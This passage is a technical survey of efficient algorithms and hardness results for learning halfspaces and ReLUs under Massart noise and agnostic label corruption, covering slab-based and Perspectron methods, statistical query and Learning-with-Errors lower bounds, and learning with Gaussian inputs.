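Under Massart noise, the true halfspace has negative loss for every weighting. So if the current w has a loss of zero or more for some weighting, w is not the true halfspace.

The second player cannot search all possible weightings, so Chen and colleagues restrict it to slabs around the current hyperplane. A slab contains the inputs with |w·x| ≤ r, all equally weighted, and must hold at least about an ε share of the data. This is enough because if w has error at least λ + 2ε, its loss is zero or more on some slab that holds at least a 2ε share of the data.

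To see why, suppose instead that the loss is negative on every slab of that size. By the threshold argument above, each such slab has an outer band, s < |w·x| ≤ r, in which the error is below λ. Removing this band leaves a smaller slab, and we can repeat the argument until the remaining slab has less than 2ε of the data. The error is below λ in every removed band, so the total error is below λ + 2ε.

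Such a slab also shows how to improve w. Let L be the average loss on the slab and g its gradient at w. Because L is convex,

g·(w − w\*) ≥ L(w) − L(w\*) > 0,

so a small step from w in the direction −g brings it closer to w\*. With a margin, the product g·(w − w\*) is at least of order γε, even when the learner estimates the loss from a sample. A standard bound for gradient descent says that the sum of these products over T steps is at most of order √T, so within about 1/(γ²ε²) steps the algorithm must reach weights with error at most η + ε. In the two-point example, the slab |w·x| ≤ 0.5 contains only the misclassified point, and the gradient step turns w towards it.

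This method avoids the impossibility result for fixed convex losses because its slab, and therefore its loss, changes with w. For halfspaces without a margin, Chen and colleagues instead divide each input by |w·x| and remove outliers. This gives a proper learner that needs poly(d, b)/ε³ examples.

The game can also simplify classifiers. Suppose the learner can query some accurate but complicated classifier h. If h is clearly better than w, then w must do badly on the inputs where the two disagree, so the second player can restrict the game to those inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that this turns any such h into a single halfspace whose error is at most ε higher. With a margin of γ, this takes about d/(γ²ε⁴) examples. Under Massart noise, an efficient learner therefore loses essentially no accuracy by having to output a halfspace.

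### How many examples efficient algorithms need

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) has since reduced the required number of examples to about 1/(γ²ε²). *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) independently achieved the same reduction. The table compares the results for halfspaces with a margin, ignoring constants and logarithms.

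| Method | Noise | Output | Order of examples | For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | Massart | List of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10¹³ |
| Chen and colleagues | Massart | Halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10¹⁰ |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues; Diakonikolas and Zarifis | Massart | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Best known efficient methods | Random classification noise | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10⁶ |
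| Unlimited computing time | Massart, at a fixed rate below 1/2 | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε) | 10⁴ |

The earlier algorithms needed at least 1/ε³ examples because they estimate the loss inside a region that may contain only an ε fraction of the data. The estimate takes about 1/ε² examples from that region, which means drawing about 1/ε³ in total. The new algorithms use every example but give more weight to those near the current hyperplane.

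The weights come from the identity for the LeakyReLU loss. Dividing (err(w, x) − λ)|w·x| by |w·x| leaves err(w, x) − λ, whose average is the classification error minus λ. The goal is to minimise this average, but it is not convex in w. The algorithms therefore hold the divisor fixed at the current w during each gradient step, which makes the loss convex. They also keep the divisor from falling much below γ, because otherwise a single input very close to the hyperplane could dominate the step.

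Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their version the Perspectron. For each new example, it makes the update

w ← w − s((1 − 2η)·sign(w·x) − y) · x / (|w·x| + γ),

where s is a step size. At η = 0, it changes w only when the prediction disagrees with the label, as in Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron. At η = 0.1, an example whose label agrees with the prediction also has an effect, but with a factor of 0.2 compared with 1.8 for a disagreement. If w is right at x and chance flips the label 10% of the time, the two effects cancel on average, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. If the flip probability there is lower, the average update moves x further onto its correct side, which does no harm.

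While the error of w is above η + ε, the average update direction has an inner product of at least ε with w − w\*. The earlier method guaranteed only order γε. Each update direction has length at most 2/γ, so the sum of the inner products over T steps is at most of order √T/γ. The error must therefore fall to η + ε within about 1/(γ²ε²) steps, each of which uses only one example. The algorithm then tests the weight vectors from different steps on new data to find one with low error.

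Reaching error η + ε thus takes about as many examples under Massart noise as under random classification noise. Under random classification noise, opt equals η, so this error is within ε of the best possible. Under Massart noise, an inefficient learner reaches opt + ε with the 10⁴ examples in the last row, while the efficient algorithms are guaranteed only η + ε with 10⁶.

The remaining gap in ε seems mostly unavoidable. Both papers cite evidence that efficient algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² examples, even under random classification noise. For the dependence on the margin γ, Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a lower bound of 1/(√γ·ε²), while Diakonikolas and Zarifis quote 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these bounds are about 30,000 and 110,000 examples, so there may still be room to improve on 10⁶.

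Chandrasekaran and colleagues also let the maximum flip probability depend on w\*·x, so labels near the true hyperplane can be less reliable, for example. Their algorithm then needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples. Its error is at most ε above what the true halfspace would have if every flip probability were at its maximum. They report that under agnostic corruption, the best known algorithms for halfspaces with a margin take time exponential in 1/γ, 1/ε or both.

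### Halfspaces that change over time

The true classifier may also change while the algorithm is learning. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study data whose distribution can change from one example to the next, with the probability of any event changing by at most Δ, the drift rate. The halfspace and the flip probabilities can both change, but the noise rate stays below η and the margin stays at least γ.

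The learner must decide how much old data to use. With W recent examples, sampling adds about 1/(γ√W) to the error of an efficient method like the Perspectron, and the distribution may have moved by WΔ. Ignoring γ, these two quantities are equal when W is about Δ^(−2/3). Ma and colleagues therefore fit a new halfspace about every Δ^(−2/3) examples, and prove that the error is at most η plus order Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors. If Δ = 10⁻⁶, the learner fits a new halfspace about every 10,000 examples, and the excess error is at most about 0.01/γ.

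The weights of the true halfspace can change a lot even when the distribution changes only a little, for example if few inputs lie between the old and new hyperplanes. Earlier analyses avoided this problem by assuming that the inputs are uniform on a sphere. Ma and colleagues do not need that assumption because they track the prediction error instead of the distance between weights.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can achieve an excess error over opt of order √Δ/γ under Massart noise, which is 0.001/γ for Δ = 10⁻⁶. Its sampling error from W examples is of order 1/W instead of 1/√W, so it can use fewer and more recent examples. Ma and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot match this excess error. Tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a broad class of efficient methods, cannot avoid an excess error that scales as Δ^(1/3), even under random classification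 noise. Under agnostic corruption, Δ^(1/3) is the best possible scaling even with unlimited computing time, and efficient learning is infeasible even without drift.

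## What stops efficient algorithms from reaching the best possible error under Massart noise?

The η + ε guarantee depends on the noisiest inputs, however rare they are. If 1% of the inputs have a flip probability of 0.4 and the rest always have correct labels, a classifier with error 0.4 meets the guarantee, although opt is only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

A learner with unlimited computing time can get its error arbitrarily close to opt. There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do this for every input distribution, or even get far below η.

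### Why the known algorithms stop at η

The efficient halfspace algorithms use a parameter λ, and their proofs require the true halfspace to have a negative LeakyReLU loss. That loss is the average of (η(x) − λ)|w\*·x|. If λ is slightly above η, every input contributes a negative amount. A smaller λ would give a smaller final error, but it could make the loss positive.

In the example above, suppose the noisy 1% of inputs lie at distance 1 from the true hyperplane, the rest lie at distance 0.01, and λ = 0.05. The noisy inputs add 0.01 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.0035 to the loss, while the clean ones subtract only 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005. The total is positive, so the proof fails.

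The same limit appears for other kinds of classifier. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2022) cites a boosting algorithm that works for any class of classifiers. Given a method that does slightly better than guessing, the algorithm reaches error η + ε under Massart noise, but no lower.

The problem becomes easy when opt is tiny. In N dimensions, about N/ε clean examples are enough to learn a halfspace to error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 examples. If opt is 10⁻⁶, all the labels are correct with probability about 90%, in which case linear programming finds a good halfspace. The problem can therefore be hard only when opt is not much smaller than 1/N.

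### How to prove a statistical query lower bound

A statistical query algorithm uses approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function f(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and gets back some number within τ of the average of f. Estimating an average this precisely from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so an efficient algorithm can make polynomially many queries, with τ no smaller than one over a polynomial. Gradient descent, most spectral methods and the 2019 halfspace algorithm fit this description.

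A lower-bound proof compares one distribution, D₀, with a large family of others, D₁ to D_s. Under D₀, the label is independent of the input, so no classifier does better than always giving the more common label. Under each of the others, a different halfspace predicts nearly all the labels correctly.

Suppose every query gets its average under D₀ as the answer. This answer is also valid for Dᵢ unless the two averages differ by more than τ, in which case the query separates Dᵢ from D₀. The learner must separate all s distributions from D₀, because any distribution left over could be the real one.

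The number that one query can separate depends on how similar the distributions are to each other. Define the correlation of Dᵢ and Dⱼ as the average, under D₀, of (Dᵢ/D₀ − 1)(Dⱼ/D₀ − 1). Suppose it is at most γ for any two different distributions and at most β for a distribution with itself. If a query separates k of them, the k differences add up to more than kτ in absolute value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they add up to at most √(kβ + k(k − 1)γ). If τ² is larger than γ, it follows that

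k < (β − γ) / (τ² − γ).

With s = 10¹², β = 1, γ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and τ = 0.001, each query separates at most about two million distributions, so the learner needs at least about 500,000 queries.

Diakonikolas and Kane construct many nearly uncorrelated distributions by hiding a one-dimensional pattern in a random direction v of n-dimensional space. The inputs follow a distribution A along v and are Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to it. If A has the same first k moments as a Gaussian (the same mean, variance, and so on up to the average k-th power), the correlation between the distributions for directions u and v is at most of order |u·v|^(k+1). Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have |u·v| ≈ 0.01, so matching five moments reduces the correlation to about 10⁻¹².

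For classification, the inputs labelled +1 follow one such pattern and the inputs labelled −1 follow another. If both patterns match the Gaussian moments, simple averages are the same for both groups, so efficient statistical query algorithms can't do noticeably better than always predicting the more common label.

### The first lower bound

Chen and colleagues proved the first statistical query lower bound for this problem in *Classification Under Misspecification*, using a connection to evolvability. Evolvability is Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as learning in which the only feedback is how well each candidate performs overall. It is equivalent to learning from correlational queries, where the learner can request only averages of the form E[y·g(x)].

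Massart noise can force a learner to rely on such queries, because the flip probabilities can change correlations in the same way as a change of input distribution. Suppose the inputs come from a fixed, known distribution P, and the adversary makes 1 − 2η(x) proportional to Q(x)/P(x) for some other distribution Q. The average of y·g(x) is then proportional to the average of f(x)g(x) under Q, where f is the true halfspace, and a classifier's excess error over opt is proportional to its error under Q. The inputs alone contain no information about Q, so the learner must learn f under an unknown distribution from correlational queries. Vitaly Feldman had already shown that this is hard for halfspaces.

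The resulting bound for error opt + ε is n^Ω(log(1/ε)), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε but grows faster than any polynomial if ε shrinks like 1/n.

The disguise requires flip probabilities near 1/2 wherever Q is much smaller than P, so opt is close to 1/2 in the hard cases. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the bound therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm whose error is a constant multiple of opt. When opt is 0.49, for example, random guessing already has error below 1.03 × opt.

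### Hiding a halfspace when opt is tiny

Diakonikolas and Kane wanted hard cases in which some halfspace is almost perfect. That halfspace can't be in the original n coordinates if both label groups match enough Gaussian moments, because any halfspace in those coordinates then outputs +1 about equally often in each group. Under Massart noise, the true halfspace must agree with the labels more often than that allows.

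They therefore hide the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree r in n variables is a linear function of the products of up to r variables, so its sign is a halfspace in at most N = (n + 1)^r dimensions, a fact the agnostic hardness proofs also use.

A Gaussian restricted to evenly spaced points is useful because its moments are almost exactly Gaussian. Restricting a standard Gaussian to either the integers or the half-integers (±0.5, ±1.5 and so on) changes its variance by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If we label the integers +1 and the half-integers −1, the two groups have the same mean and nearly the same variance, but a polynomial with 22 sign changes classifies every point from −5.5 to 5.5 correctly. Points outside that range have a total probability of about 10⁻⁸.

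According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a slightly blurred version of this pattern is enough to prove a lower bound in the agnostic model. But as in Tiegel's construction, the labels keep alternating beyond the polynomial's last sign change, which Massart noise does not allow.

The fix is to mix patterns with slightly different spacings. A small change in spacing moves the tenth point from the origin ten times as far as the first, so the mixture spreads each point into an interval that widens with distance from the origin. Near the origin, the intervals for +1 and −1 do not overlap, and every label is correct. Far from the origin, they overlap completely, and an input can have either label.

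The polynomial predicts +1 throughout this distant region, so under Massart noise at most an η share of the labels at each input there can be −1. Diakonikolas and Kane meet this limit by keeping the total share of −1 labels in the data set to order η.

Always answering +1 therefore has an error of order η, and efficient statistical query algorithms can't do much better. But the polynomial errs only in the distant region. If that region began at distance 4, it would contain about 0.006% of inputs, so with η = 0.1, opt would be at most about 0.0006%.

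These rare noisy inputs hide the polynomial p. Because the moments match, the average of p(x) must be nearly the same for both labels. That average is positive for the +1 examples, but p is negative at almost every −1 example. A few noisy −1 examples far from the origin, where p takes its largest positive values, raise the −1 average to match.

By the theorem, no statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below order η using at most exp((log N)^(1+c)) queries, each with a tolerance of at least exp(−(log N)^(1+c)). This holds even if opt is as small as exp(−(log N)^c′), for any positive constants c and c′ with c + c′ < 1. As N grows, opt goes to zero while the error bound stays fixed, so the theorem rules out an error of 100 × opt, or even opt^(1/100).

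"Order η" includes an unspecified constant factor, so at η = 0.4 this theorem might still allow an error of 0.04. Diakonikolas and Kane also prove a bound that approaches η as η approaches 1/2. Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel removed the constant in 2022. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound that rules out any error below η, which matches the known algorithms.

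### Algorithms that are not statistical query algorithms

These lower bounds need no unproven assumption, but they do not apply to algorithms that use the exact values of individual examples, of which Gaussian elimination is the standard case. Suppose each label is the sum, modulo 2, of a hidden subset of n input bits. Statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to find the subset, because the labels for different subsets are uncorrelated. Gaussian elimination finds it from slightly more than n clean examples. Diakonikolas and Kane describe methods based on Gaussian elimination as the only known exceptions among algorithms for learning classes of binary classifiers.

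In a related problem, lattice basis reduction, a 1982 method by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, can find a hidden direction if the inputs lie exactly on evenly spaced layers, even though simple averages reveal almost nothing about that direction. The method is sensitive to noise, and the Massart construction uses intervals of positive width instead of exact layers. Still, a statistical query bound can't rule out a cleverer method of this kind.

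### Learning with Errors

Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren proved that any efficient algorithm with an error far below η could be used to solve Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that much of modern cryptography assumes is hard.

In LWE there is a secret list s of n whole numbers modulo q. Each example consists of a random list x and the number

y = x·s + z (mod q),

where z is a small random error. The task is to distinguish these examples from ones in which y is random and unrelated to x. For instance, let q = 17, s = (3, 5) and x = (4, 7). Then x·s = 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 gives y = 14.

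Gaussian elimination would find s if the equations had no errors, but it fails with them because combining equations also combines their errors, which soon cover the whole range from 0 to q − 1. Least squares would find s despite the errors if the equations were not reduced modulo q.

The paper assumes that no algorithm can solve LWE in time 2^(n^β), for any β < 1, when q is at most polynomial in n and the errors are of order √n. Oded Regev and Chris Peikert showed that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. The fastest algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite for that problem takes time 2^O(n).

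The reduction turns LWE examples into labelled data for a halfspace learner:

1. Convert the problem to a continuous version, in which the coordinates of x lie between 0 and 1, y equals x·s plus a small error modulo 1, and every entry of s is +1 or −1.
2. Choose a spacing b and a number a between 0 and b, and keep only examples for which b·y is close to a.
3. Replace each remaining x with a random Gaussian vector x′ whose coordinates differ from those of b·x by whole multiples of b.

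Since the entries of s are whole numbers, x′·s equals b·y plus a multiple of b, apart from the error. The new inputs therefore lie in evenly spaced layers perpendicular to s. For example, let b = 0.5, s = (1, −1) and x = (0.3, 0.9). Then x·s = −0.6, so y = 0.4 and b·y = 0.2. Two possible values of x′ are (0.65, −0.05) and (−0.35, 0.95). They give x′·s = 0.7 and −1.3, which both equal 0.2 plus a multiple of 0.5.

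If y is unrelated to x, selecting examples by their y has no effect on x, and x′ is Gaussian. The reduction uses different layers for the examples it labels +1 and those it labels −1. True LWE examples then produce nearly the same hidden pattern as Diakonikolas and Kane's construction, while random ones produce labels almost independent of the inputs. A learner with error well below η on new data would therefore reveal which kind of examples it had received.

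The errors in LWE blur the edges of the layers, so in some narrow regions both labels are equally likely. Massart noise doesn't allow a flip probability of 1/2, so Diakonikolas and colleagues cut intervals out of the −1 inputs to leave only one label in those regions.

By the theorem, if the LWE assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below order η when η is a small positive constant. This holds even when opt is as small as 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)), for any constant ζ > 0, and even when the learner may output any classifier it can evaluate efficiently.

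The assumption must rule out more than polynomial-time attacks because the halfspace's dimension, N, is much larger than the LWE problem's dimension, n. With n = 100 and a polynomial of degree 10, N is about 10²⁰. In the proof, the degree is nearly proportional to n, so even a learner that runs in time polynomial in N takes time close to exponential in n.

| Result | Algorithms covered | Unproven assumption | Opt in the hard cases | Error ruled out |
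|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Statistical query | None | Close to 1/2 | opt + ε, for shrinking ε |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020 | Statistical query | None | 2^(−(log N)^c) | 1/(log N)^O(1) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2022 | Statistical query | None | 2^(−(log N)^c) | Below order η |
| Nasser and Tiegel, 2022 | Statistical query | None | 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)) | Below η |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | All polynomial-time algorithms | LWE takes nearly exponential time | 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)) | Below order η, for small constant η |

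All of these results concern worst-case input distributions. Efficient algorithms can reach opt + ε for some well-spread inputs, including Gaussian ones.

### Does Learning with Errors still look hard?

In late 2026, AI systems refuted some long-standing hardness assumptions and found new attacks on versions of LWE. None of these results contradicts the assumption behind the Massart theorem.

In late October, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

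The refutation led to new attacks on LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written largely by ChatGPT, gives one for secrets made of zeros and ones. The attack runs in subexponential time only if the logarithm of the error range grows more slowly than √(log n), so it does not do so for errors of size √n.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on ordinary LWE that runs in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). With a polynomial q, the attack requires errors smaller than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't cover errors of size √n either. Even if it did, it would be too slow to refute the assumption. For n = 10⁶, n/ln ln n is about 380,000, while n^0.9 is about 250,000, and the gap widens as n grows.

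The most prominent result came from Anthropic on 30 November. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasipolynomial time. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that these two problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Both are structured versions of LWE, and cryptographers use the extra algebraic structure to make implementations more efficient, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

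The Massart theorem uses the unstructured version, in which every x is an independent random list. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

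Daniel Simon separately claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved in August that the algorithm cannot work.

If someone did break unstructured LWE, the cryptographic evidence would disappear, but the statistical query bounds would still hold.

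### Why regression escapes this barrier

In linear regression with exact inliers, the median label at every input is w\*·x, which is itself a linear function. Least absolute error therefore has the right answer at each input separately. If the adversary controls each label with probability at most η, moving from w\* to w raises the expected absolute error at x by at least

(1 − 2η)|(w − w\*)·x|.

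This is never negative, so no input favours a wrong w, however the corruption varies from one input to another.

With binary labels, the median label at x is sign(w\*·x), which takes only the values +1 and −1, so in general no linear function matches it. For some inputs, the line with the least absolute error therefore misclassifies points even when every label is correct. For example, if the true classifier is sign(x) and there are 40 points at x = 1, 40 at x = 101 and 20 at x = −1, the best-fitting line a + bx is the constant 1. Its total error is 40, and it misclassifies all 20 points at x = −1. The line y = x would classify every point correctly, but its total error is 4,000 because it predicts 101 at x = 101, where the label is 1.

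If the labels were the values of x instead of their signs, the same method would return y = x exactly, even if an adversary changed a tenth of the labels at each of the three locations to any numbers.

This mismatch explains why the regression method fails for classification, but it does not prove that classification is hard, since linear programming easily separates these clean points. The lower bounds rule out other methods, and they depend on how little information a binary label gives. An uncorrupted binary label gives only an inequality for w\*, rather than the equation that an uncorrupted regression label gives. ReLU labels give equations when they are positive and inequalities when they are zero, which may be why exact recovery for ReLUs needs stronger assumptions about the inputs.

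The hard data for halfspaces become easy to learn from if the inputs and the hidden polynomial p stay the same but each uncorrupted label is the value p(x) instead of its sign. Since p is linear in the N products of the original coordinates, the problem is then linear regression with Massart noise. For any noise rate below 1/2, the algorithms based on ℓ1-minimisation can learn to predict p(x) exactly on all but an ε share of inputs, in time polynomial in N, 1/ε and the number of bits in the data.

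## How do the two models compare when the inputs are Gaussian?

The hardness results for halfspaces described so far rely on input distributions designed to make the correct halfspace hard to find. Learning becomes easier under both noise models when the inputs are standard Gaussian, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, but a large gap remains between the two. For halfspaces through the origin and noise rates below 1/2, polynomial-time algorithms reach error opt + ε under Massart noise. Under agnostic label corruption, the best known running time for the same error is d^O(1/ε²), and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can be much faster.

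### Polynomial regression under agnostic corruption

Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio gave the first efficient algorithm for the agnostic problem with Gaussian inputs. It finds the polynomial p of degree k that minimises Σ |yᵢ − p(xᵢ)| and then labels an input according to whether p(x) exceeds a threshold t. Finding p is least absolute error regression with one feature for each product of up to k coordinates, so linear programming solves it in time d^O(k).

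Unlike a linear function, a polynomial of high degree can nearly match labels of +1 and −1. Suppose some polynomial differs from the best halfspace f by at most ε on average. The labels differ from f by 2 on a fraction opt of the inputs, so this polynomial's average absolute error on the labels is at most 2·opt + ε. The fitted polynomial p does at least as well, apart from sampling error. To classify x, predict +1 if p(x) is at least a threshold t and −1 otherwise. If t is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, an example (x, y) is misclassified with probability at most |y − p(x)|/2. The classification error averaged over t is therefore at most opt + ε/2, again apart from sampling error, and the best threshold does no worse.

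Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, give a short argument for the polynomial degree this requires. They smooth f by replacing f(x) with the average of f over random points ρx + √(1 − ρ²)z, where z is Gaussian. For a halfspace, smoothing changes the function by order √(1 − ρ) on average. A polynomial of degree k then approximates the smoothed function with error at most ρ^(k+1). Keeping the smoothing error below ε requires 1 − ρ to be of order ε², and the polynomial's error is then small enough once k is of order log(1/ε)/ε². An earlier construction specific to halfspaces avoids the logarithmic factor.

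The running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but rarely practical. At ε = 0.1 the degree is about 100, ignoring constants, and a polynomial of that degree in 20 variables has about 3 × 10²² coefficients.

The fitted polynomial can also change sign many times, so a tiny change to an input may flip its label. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, prevent this by constraining the polynomial's gradient. For halfspaces, the share of inputs within distance r of the classifier's boundary is then at most of order r. If r is at most of order ε, the exponent grows only by logarithmic factors.

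### Why opt + ε takes so long

If the inputs must be exactly Gaussian, a pattern can be hidden only in the labels. Let z = v·x for a hidden unit vector v, and let the label y be +1 when |z| < 0.674 and −1 otherwise. Both labels are equally common and the average of y·x is zero, so first-degree averages give no information about v. But the halfspace z > −0.674 classifies 75% of the inputs correctly.

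Second-degree averages would reveal this pattern, but for patterns with more intervals those averages can be zero too. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) prove in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* that for every k there is a pattern with at most k + 1 intervals for which the averages of y, yz, ..., yz^(k−1) are all zero. Some halfspace beats random guessing on this pattern by order 1/k. A learner with excess error well below 1/k must therefore detect the pattern, which gives a statistical query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε).

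In *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) use linear programming duality to raise this lower bound to d^Ω(1/ε²). Some label patterns, possibly randomised, have zero correlation with every polynomial of degree k. The largest correlation such a pattern can have with a halfspace f equals the smallest average error with which a degree-k polynomial can approximate f. If that error is 2ε, f fits one of these patterns with error 1/2 − ε. Statistical query algorithms therefore cannot avoid the degree that polynomial regression needs.

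A cryptographic result extends this to all algorithms when ε is small. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, use labels that alternate between +1 and −1 on parallel slabs. Distinguishing these labels from coin tosses is as hard as Learning with Errors, although some halfspace predicts them slightly better than chance. If Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time and ε is at most 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for some c > 0, the running time is at least

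d^Ω((1/(ε√(log d)))^α)

for every α < 2, up to a cap of 2^(d^0.99). The theorem does not cover constant ε, for which polynomial regression already runs in polynomial time.

The results for ReLUs are similar. With error measured as root-mean-square error, fitting a polynomial by least squares reaches opt + ε in time d^O(1/ε^(4/3)), and the 2021 paper gives a statistical query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε). The 2023 paper also proves cryptographic hardness for ReLUs, with a smaller exponent. Under Massart noise with exact inliers, by contrast, Gaussian inputs satisfy the conditions of the ellipsoid algorithm for ReLUs, so it recovers w\* exactly in polynomial time at any noise rate below 1/2.

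### Localisation

Localisation improves a rough guess w by using only the inputs near its hyperplane. If w and w\* are at an angle θ, their halfspaces disagree on a θ/π fraction of Gaussian inputs, mostly within a distance of order θ from w's hyperplane. The algorithm keeps the inputs in a band of about that width, where the two halfspaces disagree on a constant fraction of the data. It then looks for a new w that is correct on all but a small constant fraction of the band. This halves the angle, so it halves the band's width and repeats. No round needs high accuracy, and after about log(1/ε) rounds the angle is of order ε.

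The two noise models differ in how many corrupted labels a thin band can contain. Suppose an agnostic adversary can corrupt 1% of all labels. The band |w·x| ≤ 0.05 holds about 4% of the inputs, so the adversary can flip a quarter of the labels there. Once the band shrinks to |w·x| ≤ 0.0125, the adversary can flip every label in it. The algorithm must stop before then, which leaves an error of C·opt + ε for some constant C. Awasthi, Balcan and Long developed this approach in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013). Under Massart noise, the flip probability is at most η however thin the band is, so the algorithm can continue until the error is opt + ε.

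*Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) uses a technique of this kind to give the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves error opt + ε under Massart noise when inputs are uniform on a ball. It also shows that minimising the hinge loss and averaging y·x both fail on such inputs.

A two-dimensional Gaussian example shows why averaging fails. Let w\* = (1, 0), and let the adversary flip labels only where both coordinates are positive, with probability 0.4. The average of y·x then points 14 degrees away from w\*, so the resulting halfspace disagrees with the true one on 7.8% of the inputs, no matter how much data the learner has.

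The 2015 algorithm tolerates noise rates only up to about 10⁻⁶, according to *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021). Later algorithms, including the one in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020), work for every η < 1/2 in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). They also cover a broader family of input distributions, including log-concave ones with equal spread in every direction.

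### Weaker goals under agnostic corruption

An error of C·opt + ε is useful when opt is small. Efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee it under Massart noise with arbitrary inputs, so for this goal the input distribution matters more than the noise model. A learner can also achieve (1 + μ)·opt + ε in time d^poly(1/μ) · poly(1/ε), and the statistical query bounds suggest this trade-off is close to the best possible.

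For ReLUs of the form max(0, w·x + b), a very negative b makes it difficult to achieve even a constant multiple of opt. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, give the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a constant multiple of opt for every b. They also prove that algorithms that use only averages of the form E[y·g(x)], which include many variants of gradient descent, cannot efficiently achieve this guarantee.

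Even in one dimension, a small corruption can reverse the sign of the correlation between input and label. Suppose the true function is the ReLU max(0, x − 4), and the adversary changes the label from 0 to 0.001 wherever x is negative. The corruption has an average squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of the error from predicting zero everywhere. But it contributes −4 × 10⁻⁴ to the average of xy, while the ReLU contributes only 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the average is negative. Guo and Vijayaraghavan first find a rough direction from the examples with large labels, where small corruptions have no influence, and then improve it with reweighted gradient steps.

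Smoothed agnostic learning, introduced in 2024, compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. Let opt_σ be the lowest error of any halfspace when Gaussian noise of size σ is added to each input before the halfspace classifies it. The learner sees the original inputs and must reach error opt_σ + ε. Polynomial regression is faster for this goal because the benchmark is already smooth, which removes the first of the two errors in the degree argument. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, show that for Gaussian inputs it takes time d^O(log(1/ε)/σ²), and prove a lower bound of

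d^Ω(1/(σ + ε)² + log(1/ε)).

Ignoring constants, the exponent in the upper bound at ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2 is about 115, compared with 10,000 for ordinary agnostic learning. But the error the learner has to match is also higher. Even with clean labels from a halfspace through the origin, this much smoothing gives the true halfspace an error of 6.3%. For inputs whose coordinates take only two values, *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses random bit flips instead of Gaussian noise.

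### Where Massart noise becomes hard again

The polynomial-time Massart algorithms assume that the true hyperplane passes through the origin. Adding a constant coordinate to every input would normally remove this restriction, but the inputs would then no longer be Gaussian.

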